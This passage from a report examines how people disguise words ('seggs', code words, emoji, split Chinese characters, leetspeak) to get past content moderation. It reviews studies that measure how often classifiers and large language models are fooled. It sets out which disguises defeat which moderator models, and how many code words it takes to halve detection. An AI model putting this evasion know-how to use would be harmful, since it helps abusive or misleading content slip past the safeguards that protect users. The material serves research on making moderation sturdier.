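Most attack experiments model an author who wants to get one harmful message past a classifier, tries many versions of it and stays within a limit on edits. Each assumption holds for only some users.

Users rarely invent a disguise for a single message. In Zhao's collection, more than three quarters of the channels altered words in most of the topic groups, which suggests a shared idea of what is dangerous. Hosseini's reusable respellings resemble what users do more closely than HotFlip's separate search for each text. Reuse also helps the defender, because a platform that has learned that "seggs" means "sex" can apply this to every video. The creators in the interviews believed that TikTok was doing so. A disguise must become familiar before the audience can understand it, and the platform has probably seen it by then.

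The creator who posted one video eleven times came fairly close to the 19 queries that ROCKET averaged on abusive tweets, though TextBugger and Charmer need far more queries than anyone would make by hand. Creators and attack programs differ more in the feedback they get. A program learns the classifier's score or decision after every query, while a creator sees a view count that also depends on the time of day, the topic and luck. Large communities make millions of attempts between them, but with such noisy results they can easily settle on a false rule, as the disguised "first" suggests.

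Chinese creators also use checkers such as Cizhua instead of querying Douyin's filter, much as Gil's team used its own classifier in place of Perspective. Zhao's figures measure how well the checkers agree with creators, not how well they agree with Douyin.

Experiments that allow a handful of edits per text set a realistic limit, since the videos with altered captions averaged only about three alterations each. But the limit on each word is often too strict. Writing j察 for 警察 takes a single edit, while gwy replaces all three characters of the original, and "unalive" has almost nothing in common with "kill". People limit their changes by what their audience will understand. Jones's guarantee, which allows one changed letter inside each word, would cover few of the terms that Steen, Yurechko and Klug collected.

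Some abusive authors don't alter the spelling at all, so spelling correction would not help detect them. Agarwal and Falade (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Detection*, examined 721,236 Reddit posts about climate change and gave 13,780 of them (1.9 per cent) a high score for evasion. They focused on euphemisms and misleading uses of scientific jargon. Ordinary readers could learn to recognise the euphemisms, but only experts could spot the misused jargon.

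The assumption that people who disguise words mean harm fits the fans who insult each other on Weibo, but not Deutsche Welle, the sex educators on TikTok or somebody summarising a crime film. This undermines Lee and Ng's idea that disguised words can be treated as a sign of spam. A filter that treated every disguise as suspicious would misjudge honest social media users, who disguise words because they expect a classifier to misjudge them.

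Algospeak also changes what counts as a successful attack. If a classifier wrongly removes a sex education video but allows it when the caption says "seggs", an experiment that labels the video harmful would count the second decision as an error. For the creator and the audience, the altered spelling corrected one. Teaching the classifier to read "seggs" as "sex" would bring the original mistake back unless the classifier also learned to allow the video with the normal spelling.

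## Large language models as moderators of disguised text

To moderate a video whose caption says "seggs", a program must recognise that the word means "sex" and then decide whether the video breaks the rules. A spelling corrector attempts only the first step. A small classifier maps tokens directly to labels, so when it fails, it is hard to tell which step went wrong. A large language model can attempt both steps. The operator gives it the site's rules in ordinary language along with the caption, and asks for a label, often with a reason. To change a rule, the operator edits the instructions, whereas a small classifier would need new labelled examples and more training.

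### How a model reads words it has never seen

A large language model learns by predicting the next token in huge amounts of text, much of it from the web, where misspellings are common. Suppose its tokenizer splits "idoit" into "id", "o" and "it". None of these pieces is an insult, but the sequence appears in the same kinds of sentence as "idiot", so a model that treats the two alike will predict better. The surrounding words also help. This probably explains how models handle common typos, but not how they would handle a spelling that nobody has written before.

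Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023), in *Unnatural Error Correction*, tested such spellings. They took sentences from news quizzes published between March and August 2023, which the models were unlikely to have memorised, and shuffled all the letters in each word. "Jon Rahm won", for example, became "oJn amRh wno". They asked the models to restore the sentences and measured how much of the damage each one undid:

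recovery rate = 1 − (edits from restored to original sentence / edits from scrambled to original sentence)

In one study, a fully scrambled sentence was on average about 135 edits from the original. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, reduced that to 5, a recovery rate of 96 per cent. GPT-3.5 left 37 edits and an older OpenAI model left 84. GPT-3.5, like people, relied on the first and last letters of each word. Its recovery rate rose from 73 to 90 per cent when those letters stayed in place, while GPT-4's hardly changed.

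A model might fail this test because it doesn't understand the unusual request, so the team also asked questions about scrambled passages. With these, GPT-4 kept 88 per cent of the advantage that readable passages gave it over passages of random letters.

Cao and colleagues suggest two explanations for GPT-4's ability to read scrambled text: training on text that contains many errors, and the model's size. They couldn't examine GPT-4 itself, but they tested the first explanation on Llama 2 13B, a much smaller open model, by training it further on Wikipedia articles in which they had swapped neighbouring letters in some of the words. The model became much better at restoring words with shuffled inner letters, although the added training included only simple swaps. Its answers to questions about scrambled passages improved little or not at all. Ordinary typos in the training text therefore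 probably help a model decode stranger ones, but the experiment used only one small model, and every model in the study is now several generations old.

Misspellings are easier for a byte-level model to learn than for a word-piece model. It receives "idoit" as five bytes, three of them in the same places as in "idiot", so it doesn't have to learn separately that an unrelated set of word pieces means the same thing. Consistent with this, Altıntaş and colleagues found that their byte model lost less accuracy on spelling errors than most of its word-piece counterparts. But reading bytes doesn't give a model the knowledge it needs to guess a badly damaged word. Of the open models Cao and colleagues tested, which included the byte-level ByT5, only the far larger Falcon-180B brought fully scrambled sentences any closer to the originals. ByT5 had not learned to follow instructions, so this is weak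 evidence against byte-level models. A byte-level model also has no special advantage with code words or emoji.

### Seven disguises for twenty sentences

A writer who disguises more words is more likely to get past a moderator but less likely to be understood by readers. In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) tried to measure both effects. They wrote 20 false statements about COVID-19, each 10 to 15 words long, and checked that GPT-4o recognised all of them as misinformation. GPT-4o also picked the six words in each statement that most influenced its decision. A researcher then disguised one to five of these words, starting with the most influential. Applying seven kinds of disguise to one, two, three, four and five words in each statement produced 20 × 7 × 5 = 700 altered statements.

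The study tested seven language models on two tasks. The first was to classify each statement as containing misinformation or not, using the majority of three answers. The second was to restore the disguised words, and an answer counted as correct if it was at least 95 per cent similar to the original.

Fillies and colleagues then fitted a curve to each set of results:

share detected or understood = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − m)))

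Here d is the number of disguised words, k sets how steeply the detection curve falls, and m is the number of disguised words at which the share of statements detected drops to a half. For GPT-4o-mini and code words, k is 1.48 and m is 2.71, so the curve predicts that the model will detect 93 per cent of statements with one code word, 74 per cent with two and 39 per cent with three.

The halfway point of the understanding curve is where a single reader loses most of the message. Fillies and colleagues call the corresponding point for a group "majority understandable modulation", the amount of disguise beyond which most readers can no longer follow most of what they read. This amount depends on what the readers already know.

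The table shows how many disguised words it took before a model missed half of the statements.

| Disguise | Models that reached this point within five words | Disguised words needed |
|---|---|---|
| Altered spelling that is not a word | 1 of 7 | 4.7 |
| Respelling by sound, such as "Kovit" | 2 of 7 | 4.4 and 5.0 |
| Altered spelling that is another word | 6 of 7 | 3.0 to 4.9 |
| Abbreviation | 6 of 7 | 3.6 to 4.9 |
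| Emoji | 5 of 7 | 3.1 to 4.1 |
| Paraphrase | 5 of 7 | 3.4 to 4.4 |
| Code word | 7 of 7 | 1.7 to 3.7 |

Altered spelling, which fooled Perspective in 2017, rarely fooled these models, even when it affected a third or more of the sentence. Fillies and colleagues point out that substitutions such as "3" for "e" follow well-known rules. But two or three code words were enough to fool most of the models. The figure for GPT-4o-mini is uncertain, because the paper's detailed results give 2.7 code words and its comparison of all seven models gives 3.7.

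Some of the code-word result may not be a moderation failure. Once a writer replaces the key words of a false claim with unrelated ones, the sentence no longer conveys that claim to anyone who doesn't know the code, so a model that passes it is interpreting it as most people would. An established code word such as "unalive" is different because models can learn its meaning from the web, as people do.

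The test also contained no true statements, so a model that called every odd-looking sentence misinformation would have got a perfect score. There are signs that odd appearance influenced the results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still flagged most of the statements with five emoji, although its success rate at restoring the words had already fallen below half at about three emoji.

The results on understanding are weaker still, because language models stood in for the human readers. All seven lost half of the meaning after roughly one code word, before any of them missed half of the statements as a detector. Fillies and colleagues define the best amount of disguise for the writer as the one that maximises

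share understood × (1 − share detected)

When GPT-4o-mini is both reader and detector, this product never exceeds about 4 per cent on the fitted curves for code words. If people read as GPT-4o-mini does, code words would be nearly useless for evasion. Yet they are popular, presumably because the intended readers have learned what they mean. The experiment can't show when human readers would give up, and Fillies and colleagues say tests with people are still necessary.

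Some of the understanding curves are also unreliable. A few have their halfway point at a negative number of disguised words. The halfway points for Mistral's and Qwen's models also match to four decimal places on five of the seven disguises. The match could be a mistake in the table, or both models may have failed in the same way.

The seven detectors ranged from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to models from late 2025, and two were small enough to run on a good home computer. Stronger models have come out since. Altered spelling also did little against the newer Jev, a model built to answer fixed moderation questions with probabilities. Li, Huang and colleagues tested it at Nankai University and Zhongguancun Laboratory in China for *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026). Of the harmful requests that Jev had flagged in plain spelling, it let through 9 per cent when they were written in leetspeak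 and none when they used Cyrillic lookalikes.

### Reading a character and judging a comment

Disguised spelling can be harder to detect in Chinese because a writer can split a character into its parts. The character 加 ("add") has 力 on the left and 口 on the right. A writer can type these side by side as 力口, or use the Japanese letters カロ, which look almost the same. Unicode normalisation changes neither version, because each part is an ordinary character.

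In *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied these two disguises to 980 Chinese texts and gave the original and altered versions to twelve language models. The models labelled each text as hostile to a group, abusive in some other way, harmless, or too unclear to judge. Across 176,916 pairs, the models were still right on the altered version in 75.7 per cent of the cases they had got right on the original. The share of harmful texts they missed rose by 6.1 percentage points, and the rate of false alarms on the other texts rose by 4.7 points.

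Wang and colleagues marked the words that determined each label, such as an insult or the group it targeted. The models kept 77.3 per cent of their correct decisions when only those words were disguised, 81.6 per cent when only the rest of the text was, and 68.3 per cent when both were. It's a little surprising that disguising the rest of the text had nearly as large an effect as disguising the marked words.

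Results varied widely between models. The table shows one model from each family, tested on a balanced subset of 157 texts in which both the key words and the rest of the text were disguised.

| Model | Correct decisions kept, characters taken apart | Correct decisions kept, foreign lookalikes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 98.1% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 88.2% | 76.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 85.6% | 66.7% |
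| GPT-5.5 | 83.0% | 66.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.3% | 62.8% |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 51.9% | 43.3% |

Gemini's results show that a language model can handle these disguises as text. The other models' errors are harder to explain, so Wang and colleagues asked every model to copy out the visible text and write down the intended message before giving a label. They could then look for the first step that went wrong.

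| First error in the response | Share of responses to disguised texts |
|---|---|
| Copied the visible text wrongly | 24.8% |
| Copied it correctly but recovered the wrong message | 12.0% |
| Recovered the message but chose the wrong label | 32.8% |
| None | 30.4% |

Errors of judgment are the largest group of failures, but the disguise can't have caused most of them, because by the paper's figures for each label, the models chose the right label for only about 50 per cent of the original texts. The labels were also difficult for people, and two who checked them independently agreed only moderately (0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) before they settled their differences.

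The models labelled about 45 per cent of the disguised texts correctly. They made no error at any step in 30 per cent, and in the other 15 per cent they chose the right label despite misreading the text or misunderstanding its message. Recognising the insult may be enough to choose the right label, and a model can also guess.

The split between reading errors and judgment errors also depends on how exact the copy has to be. From the loosest rule to the strictest, the share of reading errors rose from 17 to 34 per cent and the share of judgment errors fell from 39 to 27 per cent, so reading errors were more common than judgment errors under the strictest rule.

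People seem to find the altered characters easy to recognise. Two annotators were shown 572 altered forms one at a time and identified the original in 99 per cent of cases. But Wang's team had already dropped the forms its own members couldn't recognise, and nobody measured how easily people read a whole comment written this way.

Telling the models to expect disguised characters raised the share of correct decisions they kept by only 1 to 2 percentage points. Showing them a picture of the text raised the share from 76 to 81 per cent for the Japanese lookalikes but lowered it from 84 to 78 per cent for characters taken apart. Only ten of the twelve models accepted pictures, so the figures with and without pictures aren't strictly comparable. More generally, Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) found in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* that people can read some visually arranged text that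 moderation models miss.

### A small detector that keeps learning

Another approach uses a large model to assist a small classifier. Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *ContiGuard*, built such a detector for a site where new disguises keep appearing. They altered English comments in nine ways and trained the detector on one disguise after another, with 2,584 labelled examples of each. They altered both toxic and harmless comments, so the detector couldn't identify toxic ones just by spotting a disguise.

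A classifier that trains on each new disguise in turn tends to forget the old ones. ContiGuard's updates are meant to prevent this:

1. GPT-4o-mini writes notes on what the comment might mean and which parts of it suggest toxicity.
2. BERT turns the comment and the notes into two vectors, which the detector combines. The weight of the notes depends on how much the two vectors differ.
3. The detector checks how each number in the combined vector affects the scores for "toxic" and "not toxic". If a number pushes both scores in the same direction, it doesn't help to separate them, and training reduces its influence.
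4. The detector also trains on a few stored examples of earlier disguises. A penalty discourages it from changing the vectors that its previous version gave those examples.

The combination in the second step is

combined vector = (comment vector + w × notes vector) / (1 + w)

where w lies between 0 and 1. If w is 0, the notes have no effect, and if w is 1, they count as much as the comment. They can never count for more, which limits the damage from a bad guess by GPT-4o-mini.

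The table shows accuracy after ContiGuard had trained on all nine disguises. A detector that guessed would score about 50 per cent.

| Disguise | Perspective | OpenAI's moderation service | ContiGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols inserted | 77% | 66% | 86% |
| Letters repeated | 65% | 52% | 87% |
| Letters swapped | 70% | 61% | 85% |
| Letters removed | 61% | 56% | 84% |
| Lookalikes, as in "id10t" | 65% | 51% | 90% |
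| Letters masked | 63% | 59% | 83% |
| Abbreviations and slang | 51% | 51% | 81% |
| A claim of expertise added | 66% | 84% | 92% |
| Unrelated words added | 64% | 81% | 90% |
| Average | 64.7% | 62.5% | 86.5% |

ContiGuard's lead of nearly 22 points over Perspective exaggerates the method's value, because ContiGuard had trained on thousands of examples of these exact disguises and Perspective had not. Kang and colleagues had also kept only altered comments that fooled existing detectors, such as one based on Llama 3.

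It is fairer to compare ContiGuard with detectors trained on the same examples. Training BERT on one disguise after another gave 78.3 per cent accuracy, and the best of eight existing methods for avoiding forgetting gave 81.0. Training on all the disguises together gave 85.9, so ContiGuard lost no accuracy by receiving them one at a time. Most of its advantage came from the notes. Removing them lowered accuracy to 82.0 per cent, while removing the stored examples lowered it only to 84.7.

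GPT-4o-mini did much worse as the moderator than as the adviser. On its own, it labelled 85.8 per cent of the unaltered comments correctly but only 69.5 per cent of the disguised ones. Fillies and colleagues got a seemingly conflicting result, in which the same model still caught most statements with altered spelling. Kang's team, however, had selected comments that detectors had misclassified, and their test included harmless comments, which a model that flags too readily can get wrong. On NoisyHate, a collection of disguised comments written by people, GPT-4o-mini reached 80.1 per cent by itself, but ContiGuard still did better.

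The nine disguises arrived in labelled batches. On a real site, someone must first notice a new disguise and label examples of it. Until then, the detector may be close to useless against it. When Kang and colleagues trained BERT on a single disguise, it did little better than guessing on many of the others. The figures for ContiGuard were measured after each update, so they don't show how well it detects a new disguise before the update.

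### What it costs to read every comment

Kang and colleagues also ran ContiGuard without GPT-4o-mini's notes after training, and it processed about 220 comments a second. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the general-purpose language models took a median of 4 to 24 seconds per decision, and Jev took 0.7 seconds.

The difference in speed hardly matters for a newspaper. The New York Times received 11,000 comments a day in 2017. At 4.6 seconds per comment, GPT-6 Astra would need about 14 hours to read them one by one, while the small detector would need less than a minute. A few copies of GPT-6 Astra running in parallel would easily keep up.

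The sums look different at the scale of Perspective's 500 million requests a day, or about 5,800 a second. At 220 comments a second, 27 copies of the small detector could keep up. A model that takes 4.6 seconds would have about

5,800 × 4.6 ≈ 27,000

comments in progress at any moment. This is only a rough guide to cost, since the measured times include delays on the network and one machine can work on many comments at once. But a model with hundreds of billions of parameters also does far more computing per comment than BERT, which has 110 million, and running more copies in parallel doesn't reduce that.

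An operator can save most of the expense by giving the large model only the comments that the small one finds difficult. The average cost of a comment is then

cost of small model + share passed on × cost of large model

If the large model costs 100 times as much per comment as the small model and receives 5 per cent of the comments, the average cost per comment is 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6 times that of the small model, compared with 100 times if the large model handled every comment.

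Large platforms seem to moderate in stages. Yang and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which an automated classifier, either a BERT-style model or a large language model, decides the clear cases and people review the uncertain ones. Facebook's layered spam detection works similarly. TikTok's count of automatically flagged videos doesn't separate small classifiers from large models. Jigsaw's explanation for closing Perspective suggests that some of Perspective's users were already moving to general-purpose models.

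Disguised spelling is a problem for a system of this kind because the first model may be confident and wrong. The toy classifier from the start of this report gives "you are an idoit" a score of only 0.18. If the operator passes on only comments that score between 0.4 and 0.6, this one will never reach the large model, even if that model could have interpreted it correctly.

The operator could also send the large language model any comment that contains mixed alphabets, digits inside words or spellings missing from a dictionary. Many of these comments will be harmless, but checking them with the more capable model takes only some computing time.
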